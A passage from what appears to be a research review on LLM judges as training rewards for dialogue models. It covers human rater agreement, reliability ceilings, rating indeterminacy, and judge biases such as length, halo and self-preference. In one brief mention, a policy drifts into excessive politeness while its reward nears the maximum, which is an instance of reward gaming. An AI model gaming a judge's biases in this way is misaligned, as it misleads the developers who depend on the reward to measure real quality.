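- When both texts were the same kind of writing, its accuracy fell to 80.7%.
- When GPT-4o wrote both texts for the same request, one with a sample of the author's writing to imitate and one without, accuracy fell to 67.8%.

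In the hardest condition, GPT-4.1 was not significantly better than BLEU (63.1%), an old measure that counts shared sequences of words. Some of the errors may not be real, because seeing a sample of someone's writing doesn't guarantee a successful imitation. But this condition most resembles GRPO, where one policy writes every reply to the same conversation and the judge has to tell them apart by style.

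The results were worst where the author's sample was short. For Reddit posts, with samples averaging 38 words, the best combination of measures was right in 30 of 56 cases (53.6%) in the hardest condition, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Accuracy was also close to chance for office emails with samples averaging 328 words, so length doesn't fully explain the results. Jangra and colleagues suggest that the people who wrote those emails all sounded much alike. Even the Reddit samples, though, were more than twice as long as a typical DailyDialog line.

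Words that mark a speaker's style can also change the content. In Zhu's study, the large model GLM-4.7 turned a plain sentence about spending the weekend training into a line for Zhongli, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. The line was about the power of rock, the study of alchemy and a contract with the land of Liyue, which are recognizably Zhongli's subjects but weren't in the original sentence. A judge gave GLM-4.7's rewrites an average of 4.9 out of 5 for matching the characters. Human raters gave them 3.0 for naturalness, which Zhu defined as authentic expression without forced catchphrases, and 3.2 for preserving the meaning.

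### Human agreement by criterion

If style is harder to score than content, people should agree less about it. Four recent studies had people rate both style and content on the same material. Two are the studies by Jangra and colleagues and by Zhu. The third, *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2026), generated online debates among four to six speakers. The fourth is *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026).

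| Study | What people rated | Measure | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jangra and colleagues | 396 pairs of texts, three raters | Share of matching answers | Content 0.779, style 0.641, usefulness 0.400 |
| Zhu | 450 rewritten lines, five raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Meaning 0.608, naturalness 0.561, usability 0.545 |
| Penzo and colleagues | 96 debates, two raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Consistency of stance 0.81, development of stance 0.49, choice of addressees 0.37 and 0.41, quality of argument 0.23, naturalness 0.00 |
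| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | 100 short stories | Share of matching labels | Four quality checks 92.3% to 100%, style 89.3%, tone 84.6%, genre 80.6% |

The four studies use different measures, so only comparisons within a study are very informative. All four appear to support the expectation, but some of these comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem.

The study by Jangra and colleagues is the most relevant because its raters compared texts with a sample of a particular author's writing. They chose which of two generated texts covered the requested content better, which was closer to the author's style, and which they would use if they had to write the piece themselves. The content question had four possible answers and the style question had five, so random answers would match more often on content. If all answers are assumed to be equally likely, agreement corrected for chance is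 about 0.71 for content and 0.55 for style, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the gap. When the same raters repeated the task on 129 of the pairs a month later, the three questions came out in the same order, with 0.736 for content, 0.615 for style and 0.385 for which text they would use.

However, the most common answer on all three questions was that both texts would do. When Jangra and colleagues compared the human choices with automatic measures of style, they could use only the cases where a rater had picked one text over the other. The three raters had done so for 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 pairs. People who rarely pick either text will often give matching answers simply because of that, so much of the 0.641 agreement may reflect a shared inability to tell the texts apart. On the cases where raters did choose, GPT-4.1's agreement with them was close to chance (an average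 alpha of 0.08), and no automatic measure got above about 0.10. These raters apparently found matching an individual's style even harder than 0.641 suggests.

Zhu's gap of 0.05 between meaning and naturalness is small, and Zhu gives no confidence intervals for it. Sounding natural is also different from sounding like a particular character. The raters knew role-playing dialogue well and may have already known something about the characters. Raters have no such knowledge when the lines come from an anonymous "Speaker 1".

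Rater agreement varied most on the debates. Penzo and colleagues defined naturalness as the quality of a conversation's flow, tone and word choice, and their two raters agreed on it no better than chance. One rater had a background in philosophy and the other in computer engineering, which the researchers think may have influenced what each considered natural. The scores also had little room to differ, because average naturalness was between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 for every model and method. This can't fully explain the low agreement, since the raters reached an agreement of 0.49 on how realistically speakers' stances developed, where average scores were even higher.

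Raters agreed most by far on consistency of stance, even though it is arguably the criterion in the table closest to intentionality. It measures whether speakers keep arguing for the side they started on. Penzo and colleagues gave the raters the topic and each speaker's initial stance, which explains the difference, because the raters only had to check the messages against a known position. They would probably have agreed less if they had needed to infer that position first.

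The short-story study provides little evidence here. It uses "style" to mean whether a story is mainly description, action or dialogue, not an individual's manner. Its higher agreement figures for quality are also misleading. Each quality check was a yes-or-no question that most stories passed, so raters could often agree without discriminating much between stories. If two people each passed a random 95% of the stories, they would agree on 90.5% of them, close to the 92.3% that the human raters reached on whether a story followed its prompt. Genre had nine options, so 80.6% agreement there is much further above chance.

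The word "intent" can be just as misleading. Zhu also had the judge score "intent preservation", but defined it as faithfulness to the original statement, which is a measure of content. Gandhi and colleagues didn't publish their definitions of intentionality and style, so readers can't tell which of these other studies measured something similar.

### Agreement about a speaker's goal

Deng and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people agree about a speaker's goal. Before simulating users, they had GPT-4o read real dialogues and write a profile of each user, covering background, emotional vocabulary, behavior, attitude toward the assistant, views on empathy and responsibility, and the goal behind the messages. Two of the researchers rated 50 profiles for how well the dialogue supported each part.

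The intraclass correlation was 0.838 for attitude toward the assistant but only 0.553 for the goal (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.75). Both figures are for the average of the two raters, and correspond to about 0.72 and 0.38 for a single rater. Deng and colleagues explain that users usually express their attitude openly, while identifying a goal takes more interpretation.

The raters' task was easier than scoring intentionality because they read a whole dialogue instead of one line and judged a proposed goal instead of inferring one. However, both rated most goals as well supported, with averages of about 4.2 out of 5, and such bunching lowers the correlation. Ratings for part of the user's background were bunched even more, with an average of nearly 4.9 and a correlation of just 0.465. A better test would be to have several people independently write down the purpose of the same line,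 then measure how often their answers match.

### When judges agree well with people

Judges can agree moderately well with human raters on some subjective qualities. In the same study, Deng and colleagues had three trained raters and GPT-4o follow the same instructions to score 70 dialogues between chatbots and simulated users in emotionally and ethically difficult situations. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human score was 0.652 for empathy and 0.537 for respectful tone. It was lower for ethical guidance (0.339) and for specificity and engagement (0.382), although the latter criterion depends partly on whether a reply uses the details the user has given.

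With 70 dialogues, the approximate 95% range is 0.49 to 0.77 for empathy and 0.11 to 0.53 for ethical guidance. The difference is therefore probably real, which suggests that emotional qualities are not always the hardest to judge. The human raters also agreed most about empathy, though their reliability varied only from 0.675 to 0.720 across the four criteria.

The correlations may be higher than a judge would achieve in training. The dialogues came from five chatbots of very unequal quality. The judge gave Cosmo-3B an average of 4.2 out of 10 for empathy, while the others averaged between 6.5 and 7.4. A judge can get a good correlation on this mixture by recognizing the weakest chatbot, but in GRPO all the replies in a group come from the same model. This affects all four criteria, however, so it doesn't explain why empathy came first.

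Agreement was higher still in *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 452 spoken conversations. Its 1,712 criteria are specific yes-or-no checks, each written for a single conversation, such as whether a reply avoids mentioning leather products. They test whether a model remembers earlier details, follows standing instructions, stays consistent and handles spoken corrections. The best of the six judges, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, and the weakest reached 0.765. For yes-or-no scores, kappa equals the Pearson correlation when both raters give the same share of yeses, so these figures are roughly comparable with the 0.34 for intentionality. But the material, judges and scales all differed, so the wording of the criteria can't explain the whole difference in agreement.

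### A named tone and an individual's style

Empathy and respectful tone are a different kind of criterion from stylistic alignment. Respectful tone has a general standard. Deng and colleagues described the levels of their scale, from offensive or aggressive at the bottom to consistently warm, thoughtful and professional at the top. A rater can apply that description to anyone's reply, using ordinary knowledge of how people talk. Stylistic alignment has no general standard, because the right tone is the one the particular speaker would have used.

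A respectful tone and a stylistic match can conflict. If the real speaker said "Nope. Ask Dave.", then "I'm so sorry, I don't know, but Dave may be able to help you" is more respectful but a worse match. The excessively polite policy that Gandhi and colleagues trained might have scored high on respectful tone while sounding like very few of the people it was supposed to imitate. A judge's good results on tone or empathy are therefore weak evidence that it can score stylistic alignment. Jangra and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. Their raters usually picked neither of two texts over the other, although GPT-4o had written only one of them to imitate the author.

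Checking a known intention also differs from inferring one. In some of the conversations Gosai and colleagues recorded, people change their minds mid-sentence, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." A model has to infer that the speaker wants six, but the judge doesn't, because the people who recorded the requests knew what they wanted and also wrote the criteria. Developers working with existing conversations can rarely ask the speakers what they meant, and in DailyDialog the speakers are fictional.

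## How much human raters agree, and the limit this sets

Since developers can rarely ask the speakers, they check a judge against a panel's ratings. Those ratings contain some noise, so even a perfect judge would not match them exactly. The agreement ceiling is the highest correlation with the panel that can be expected from any scorer. Gandhi and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.34 for intentionality, which could be fairly close to that ceiling or far below it, depending on how well their annotators agreed.

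### Where the ceiling comes from

Imagine that a very large number of people rate each reply for intentionality, and call the average of their ratings the reply's true score. One person's rating is then the true score plus an error, which might come from a misreading, an unusually strict view of the scale or simple tiredness. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance in that person's ratings that comes from the true scores:

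R₁ = V(true) / [V(true) + V(error)]

This is also the correlation to expect between two such raters, because the true scores are all that their ratings have in common.

A perfect scorer would give every reply its true score. The covariance between its scores and one person's ratings is V(true), so the correlation is:

V(true) / √(V(true) · [V(true) + V(error)]) = √R₁

The ceiling is higher than the reliability because a perfect scorer adds no error. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, a perfect scorer's ratings would correlate with either person's at 0.55. A scorer can exceed the ceiling on one sample by luck, or because its developers tuned it to that sample, but we shouldn't expect it to do so on new replies.

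Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling, since their errors partly cancel. With k raters the error variance falls to V(error)/k, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

Rₖ = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

Averaging the ratings of three raters, each with a reliability of 0.3, gives a reliability of 0.56 and raises the ceiling to 0.75. Larger panels can provide a good standard even when individual ratings are quite noisy. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent the meaning of language, reports reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84 for averages of eight ratings, so its ceilings are 0.85 to 0.92. By the same formula, a single rating in that study had a reliability of only about 0.24 to 0.40.

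In real datasets, the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement vary from item to item. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a version of the ceiling that allows for both. The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels. To test this, Cumlin split the raters in four datasets into halves, estimated the ceiling from one half, and compared its square with the correlation between the halves. For one collection of speech recordings, the squared ceiling was 0.798 and the correlation was 0.801. The largest error was on another speech collection, where the squared ceiling was 0.258 and the correlation was 0.297. A standard intraclass correlation was much less accurate on film ratings, where some films had five ratings and others hundreds. It put the reliability at 0.898, but the halves correlated at 0.728.

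### What a correlation of 0.34 could mean

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the judge tracks the true scores:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √R

The table applies this to 0.34, assuming first that the judge's scores were compared with one person's ratings and then that they were compared with the average of three people's ratings.

| Reliability of one rater | Ceiling with one rater | 0.34 corrected | Ceiling with three raters | 0.34 corrected |
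|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, correcting the observed correlation of 0.34 for rater noise raises it to 0.62, so much of the judge's apparent failure comes from noisy human ratings. If the reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is only 0.38, and the judge itself is poor. A developer would respond differently in each case, because averaging three raters should raise the observed correlation to about 0.47 in the first case but only to about 0.37 in the second, with no change to the judge.

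Any row could apply to the 0.34 for intentionality, but two other studies suggest roughly which rows are plausible. Deng and colleagues collected ratings of users' goals with a single-rater reliability of about 0.38, which would make the corrected figure 0.55. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated whether a model's interpretations of what someone had said were accurate, coherent and faithful to nuance. Their single-rater reliability was between 0.49 and 0.55, which would make the corrected figure 0.46 to 0.48. If intentionality resembles these tasks and Gandhi and colleagues used one rater per reply, Claude was a mediocre judge of intentionality rather than a very bad one.

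The correction adds uncertainty. The 95% range for a correlation of 0.34 with 50 samples ran from 0.07 to 0.56, and dividing by a ceiling of 0.55 widens it to between 0.12 and slightly over 1, an impossible value. This range also assumes that the developer knows the reliability exactly. If two raters correlate at 0.3 over 50 replies, their true reliability could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that underestimating reliability inflates the corrected correlations, and it clips any that exceed 1. A corrected value near 1 from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the judge agrees with human raters.

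The general formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the judge's and the panel's reliabilities. For a reward, it makes more sense to correct only for the panel's reliability, because noise in the judge's scores enters training, while noise in the human ratings affects only the validation.

A judge can also score well below the ceiling and still do better than a person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used ratings of language learners' fluency from 80 people. The average rating had a reliability (R₈₀) of 0.979, so a perfect scorer would correlate with it at 0.99. A single trained rater had a reliability (R₁) of only 0.371, so one rater's correlation with the average should be √(R₁ · R₈₀), or 0.60. The measured correlation was 0.62. An automatic scorer that reached 0.70 would therefore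 be far from perfect but better than a typical rater. By the same reasoning, a correlation of 0.34 with a single annotator would be slightly better than another person's if single-rater reliability were 0.3, and much worse if it were 0.8.

Knowing the ceiling helps a developer tell how much of a low correlation comes from noisy ratings. Cumlin analyzed DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.873 on a full set of 2,500 clips but only 0.392 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling also fell, from 0.954 to 0.701. The program therefore reached about 92% of the ceiling on the full set and 56% on the distorted clips. Noisier ratings explain some of the drop, but the program was also worse at judging the distorted clips.

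### Judges that agree with people more than people agree with each other

Because the ceiling is higher than the agreement between two people, a good judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) reports an example in dialogue. One model played a customer with a given personality, and another played a booking assistant. Human annotators and two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then compared pairs of these dialogues and chose which assistant the customer would find more satisfying. Two annotators rated each of 175 pairs.

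| Comparison | Matching answers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator, ties included | 59.0% | 0.337 |
| Two annotators, ties included | 47.4% | 0.189 |
| Judge and annotator, ties excluded | 76.3% | 0.525 |
| Two annotators, ties excluded | 65.1% | 0.304 |

Ties account for part of the judges' lead. Annotators answered "About the same" in 22% of their ratings, while GPT-5-mini declared a tie on 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 on 0.6%. If annotators declared ties independently of each other, two annotators would disagree on about 34% of pairs because only one of them declared a tie. A judge that never declares a tie would disagree with an annotator for this reason on only 22% of pairs.

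Even when Shoaeinaeini and colleagues excluded ties, the judges agreed with annotators more often (76.3%) than annotators agreed with each other (65.1%). A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one dialogue in each pair really is better, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 65.1% when p is about 0.775. A perfect judge would then agree with an annotator about 77.5% of the time, only slightly more often than these judges did.

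This is approximate, since the two percentages don't cover exactly the same pairs. Under the model, a bias that judges and annotators share, such as a weakness for friendly wording, also counts as being right. No actual customers with these personalities took part, so the study can't show whether the judges and annotators correctly identified what would satisfy them. Still, the result is a reason not to read a kappa of 0.337 as proof of a bad judge. Someone who saw that figure without the human figure would probably have rejected two judges that were doing about as well as the annotators' noise allowed.

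The difference in how people and the judge treat ties could matter more in training than it did here. When people see no difference between two replies but the judge always finds one, GRPO updates the policy on a distinction that people don't make.

### Near-identical ratings with a low alpha

Sometimes raters give almost the same scores but still have a very low kappa or alpha. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students rated GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They checked whether each of four legal steps was present, then rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive each step was and how concise the whole analysis was.

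| What the students rated | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step was present | 97% identical | Kappa 0.14 |
| Comprehensiveness | 87% within one point | Alpha 0.09 |
| Conciseness | 91% within one point | Alpha 0.11 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to ratings that bunch at the top of the scale, and the figures for the yes-or-no check support this. The students marked about 98% of steps as present, so random answers in the same proportions would have matched 96.45% of the time. The students matched 96.94% of the time. Kappa divides their gain over chance, 0.49 percentage points, by the largest possible gain, 3.55 points, which gives 0.14.

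The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which steps were missing, not just a quirk of the formula. The published averages and spreads imply that the students marked a step as missing only 13 times, across 11 of the 240 steps. They never all agreed that a step was missing, and for nine of the 11 steps only one student thought so. Their 97% agreement came almost entirely from steps that were obviously there. A reward has to separate better replies from worse ones, and these ratings are very little help with that.

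The low alpha also limits what the study can show about its judges. Raina and colleagues compared three judges with the students' average ratings of comprehensiveness and found Spearman correlations of 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The judges agreed much better with each other, with an alpha of 0.41, and Raina and colleagues conclude that they follow a shared pattern of their own instead of human judgment. But if we treat the students' alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of only 0.23, which limits a judge's expected correlation with that average to about 0.48. Dividing GPT-5.5's 0.33 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.69. The correction is rough because alpha only approximates reliability, and it is very unstable when alpha is as low as 0.09. It therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5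 judged well, but the weak correlations are also poor evidence that it judged badly.

Alpha fell so low because reliability depends on the replies as well as the raters. V(true) in the formula for R₁ is the spread in quality among the replies, which shrinks when they are all about equally good. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same ceiling from the spread of true quality, the variance of the votes and the number of votes per item. If the error variance is 0.4 and the true scores have a variance of 1.2, one rater's reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. If the error variance stays the same but the true scores have a variance of only 0.1, reliability drops to 0.2 and the ceiling to 0.45.

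Researchers can raise agreement by choosing varied items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge ratings of 300 samples of model behavior, selected to cover a wide range of scores, and notes that this selection raises its agreement figures. Even so, the correlation was 0.60 for guardedness and only 0.14 for deference. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the guardedness correlation to 0.78. Such averages are useful for ranking models, but a judge used in training has to score individual replies.

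The replies in a GRPO group probably differ less from one another than the replies in a varied validation sample do, so a panel that was reliable on the sample may be much less reliable on the replies the policy learns from.

### Two reliable panels with different standards

The ceiling calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If everyone on a panel makes the same mistake about a reply, the mistake stays in the average and becomes part of the true score. The true score is only the average rating that people like the panel's members would give. Reliability then looks high, and correcting for noise can't reveal the shared mistake.

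Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, showed how large this problem can be in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. SummEval tests summarization, not dialogue, but it has the rare advantage that two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, rated the same 1,600 summaries with the same instructions. Narayanan had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct score every summary and compared its scores with each panel's average.

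| Quality | Judge and experts | Experts' ceiling | Judge and crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' ceiling | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.890 | 0.030 | 0.911 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.982 | 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.943 | 0.028 | 0.908 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.845 | 0.073 | 0.907 | 0.072 |

This judge would seem fairly good to a developer who had only the expert ratings and useless to one who had only the crowdworkers' ratings. Both panels were reliable, so correcting for rater unreliability makes almost no difference. The correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence from 0.030 to 0.033.

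Using a better judge didn't bring agreement with the crowdworkers either. Over six versions of Qwen, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.019 and 0.053. A weak judge can't explain this, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest judge did. Narayanan also ruled out summary length, which barely correlated with the crowdworkers' ratings, and a tendency to rate general quality instead of the specific quality asked about, since the two panels' overall scores correlated at only 0.068.

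The crowdworkers' ratings had something in common, since one worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Part of this agreement came from the article being summarized, which explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their average ratings, against about 6% expected by chance. The system that wrote the summary, one of 16, explained about 1%, no more than chance, whereas it explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings. But the reliability of the crowdworkers' average was about 0.83, so articles and systems together account for only a small part of their agreement. The rest must come from individual summaries or from how the task presented them, and Narayanan did not identify the cause.

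If the conversation itself raised or lowered all of a panel's ratings equally, that shift would be no use in training, because GRPO subtracts the mean score of the group of responses to the same conversation.

None of this shows that the experts were right. They also had an advantage on reliability, because they rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Some of that rise may come from correcting mistakes, but raters who move toward each other's scores no longer make independent errors, so the formula overstates their reliability.

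It is hard to know how common such splits are, because only SummEval, of the 13 collections used to validate judges that Narayanan examined, allowed this comparison on individual items. A similar split could arise over intentionality if one panel read the criterion strictly and another leniently. Even if both panels were highly reliable, a judge that matched one would agree poorly with the other.

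### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

Raters on the same panel can also follow different readings, and averaging their scores hides the disagreement. In the lost cat example, raters who take the real line as a distraction and raters who take it as a hint would give opposite scores, 5 and 1, to two of the replies, and both groups would give the third a 3. If half the panel follows each reading, all three replies average 3. V(true) and the ceiling are then zero for these replies, even though every rater applied the definition correctly. A judge that gave all three a 3 would match the panel's averages exactly but disagree with every rater about the two replies that divided the panel.

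One person may also consider several ratings defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise from missing context or a vague definition, and both can affect ratings of intentionality. Most rating tasks make people choose one answer anyway, which hides whether they considered others reasonable. If 60% of raters say that a reply pursues the speaker's purpose and 40% say it doesn't, each rater may be sure of their answer, or all of them may have found both answers reasonable and had to pick one. The recorded ratings are the same in either case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which answers raters considered reasonable only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to do when several answers fit. An option such as "maybe" achieves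 this if the instructions reserve it for replies where both yes and no are reasonable.

This affects the comparison with a judge because judges differ in how they choose when more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had rated a summary "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent", and the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. Two raters who agree on which answers are reasonable can therefore disagree often when each must pick one, and a judge that happens to settle doubtful cases as people do can appear better than it is.

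In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a judge. A judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices, where raters must pick one answer, could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by their own method, which asks raters for every answer they consider reasonable. The 31% is a worst case and depends partly on simulation. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and they varied that assumption over the range they had measured in the judges. When people rarely accept a second answer, some measures based on forced choices do nearly as well, provided they compare the whole distribution of ratings and not just the most common one.

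Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more broadly that disagreement between annotators is often informative, and that reducing it to a single correct label loses that information. One of Plank's examples is close to intentionality. A person asks a friend whether everything is OK, and the friend replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators have to decide whether that means yes or no, and either answer is plausible. Plank reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention, and calls the plausible differences "human label variation".

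Ratings alone don't show which disagreements are errors and which are meaningful variation, and Plank calls separating the two an important open challenge. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical framework that splits differences between labels into several sources, including the item's difficulty, the annotator's bias and temporary noise from the situation. The framework can assume either one truth shared by all annotators or a separate truth for each, and it includes a diagnostic for which assumption fits a task better. The agreement ceiling makes sense only if annotators share one truth. If each has a separate truth, the average is a compromise between them, and a judge could predict one person's ratings better than √R₁ by learning how that person interprets the dialogue.

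Developers who treat disagreement as information must still choose whose reading to reward or how to combine the readings, because a training reward has to be one number. But they have a reason to keep the individual ratings, as Plank urges. For the 50 samples that Gandhi and colleagues used, individual ratings would show whether the middling scores came from annotators who all saw a partial match or from annotators who disagreed about what the speaker was trying to do.

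## Where the judge's reading departs from the raters'

A low correlation between a judge and a panel comes partly from disagreement among the raters and partly from the judge's own errors. In GRPO, an error that shifts the scores of all replies to a conversation equally cancels out. Errors harm training when they favor some of those replies over others for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

### Length and politeness

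A long reply is more likely to contain something that fits the criterion. In the lost cat example, an invented reply such as "It's been a while, hasn't it? Let's get lunch. My sister's cat just had kittens, by the way" covers all three readings of the real line. Few people talk like this, but a judge that checks for matching content may score it above a short reply with one clear purpose.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of the same article, and the longer one won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't show that length itself caused the wins, because a longer summary may cover more of the article.

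*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, with more elaboration but no new facts. In other pairs, the longer response was more complete. Three judges favored the padded version, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44 (0 means no preference). The same judges picked the more complete response 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognize completeness but also rewarded padding.

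Other judges show little or no such bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), none of 21 judges had a verbosity bias above 0.011 on a standard set of chatbot questions, although the result covers only one rubric and one measure of length. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), where the conversations are closer to everyday dialogue, GPT-5 scored how fairly service agents handled complaints, and wordier agents gained no advantage. A developer therefore has to measure length bias for the particular judge and criterion.

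The evidence on politeness is more indirect. Gandhi and colleagues' reward had no criterion for politeness, yet one of their policies became excessively polite while its reward approached the maximum. A politer version of a blunt line such as "Nope. Ask Dave." can keep its purpose and nearly all its information, so only a judge that assesses manner would give the politer version a lower score.

### One impression across several criteria

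A judge's scores may show a halo effect, just as teachers who like an essay overall tend to give it good marks even for its weak points. The judge might give "Oh no, you poor thing, she must mean the world to you" high scores for intentionality and style because it is warm and fluent, even though the real speaker went on to ask about another pet.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 judges that scored 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. Good essays tend to do well on every skill, so Sunkavalli removed the effects of essay quality and judge severity before measuring how much each judge's five scores still correlated. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

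Human raters show halo too. Sunkavalli compared judges and trained raters on the same two sets of English essays. On the first set, the judges' median halo was 0.19 and the raters' was 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' was 0.37 and the raters' was 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because an earlier version, which used different essays for judges and people, found more halo in the judges.

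Halo can therefore raise agreement as well as lower it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in one widely used collection of rated chatbot replies. A judge could agree with the correctness ratings by scoring only helpfulness. Likewise, if people and judges both score intentionality by general impression, their agreement is little evidence that either measured intentionality.

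### One call per criterion or one for all

Sunkavalli tried to reduce halo by asking for each score in a separate call. With six of the cheaper judges, this reduced halo in five and lowered the median from 0.31 to 0.16.

Separate calls can also improve accuracy when the material is long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a benchmark of 2,458 yes-or-no checks on AI-written research reports and on the logs of coding agents. They then tested what happened when a judge handled several checks in one call. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to one check per call. (The measure averages accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied checks.)

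| Judge | Reports, four checks per call | Coding logs, two per call | Coding logs, four per call | Coding logs, five per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.5 | −9.5 | −15.4 | −21.7 |

The coding logs average 49,400 tokens and the reports 7,100. Peng and colleagues attribute the large losses in accuracy to evidence scattered over a long log. A short conversation with one reply has far less text to search, so batching would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. But Peng and colleagues removed checks that required subjective judgment, so their results don't show how batching affects a criterion like style.

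Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges on nine human-rated datasets, four of them dialogue, using either a separate call for each criterion or a single call for the whole rubric. Their main findings were the same either way. Separate calls cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. That is a modest extra cost for reducing the halo effect, but none of these studies shows that separate calls make scores for intentionality or style more accurate.

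### Text like the judge's own

Judges often favor text that resembles their own. This may be because a model tends to score text higher when it can easily predict the words. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this explanation along with similarity and familiarity. A judge with this tendency might prefer "I hope she comes home soon. It must be so hard not knowing" to "Fingers crossed. Getting another one?", although the second reply is closer to the real line.

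In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that predictability doesn't fully explain this self-preference. Even among the outputs they found easiest to predict, judges favored their own by a ratio of 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health conversations (a ratio of 1 means no favoritism).

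Style seems to be an important part of why LLM judges prefer their own output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge lists of story requirements that models had selected from a shared pool, so no model's writing style was visible. Self-preference disappeared, but it came back when the researchers labeled a list as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true.

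This bias could have affected the training by Gandhi and colleagues, since Qwen was both the judge and the starting point for the policy. If the judge favored the replies in each group that were more typical of Qwen, training would push the policy toward Qwen's style and away from the speaker's. That would be especially damaging to a reward for stylistic alignment, but nobody has measured whether it happened.

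### Intentions that a reply never expresses

A judge can also credit a reply with a purpose that its words don't support. For example, it could treat the plain question "Do you know where she went?" as a gentle way to prepare the friend for bad news, and give the reply full marks for matching a hint in the real line.

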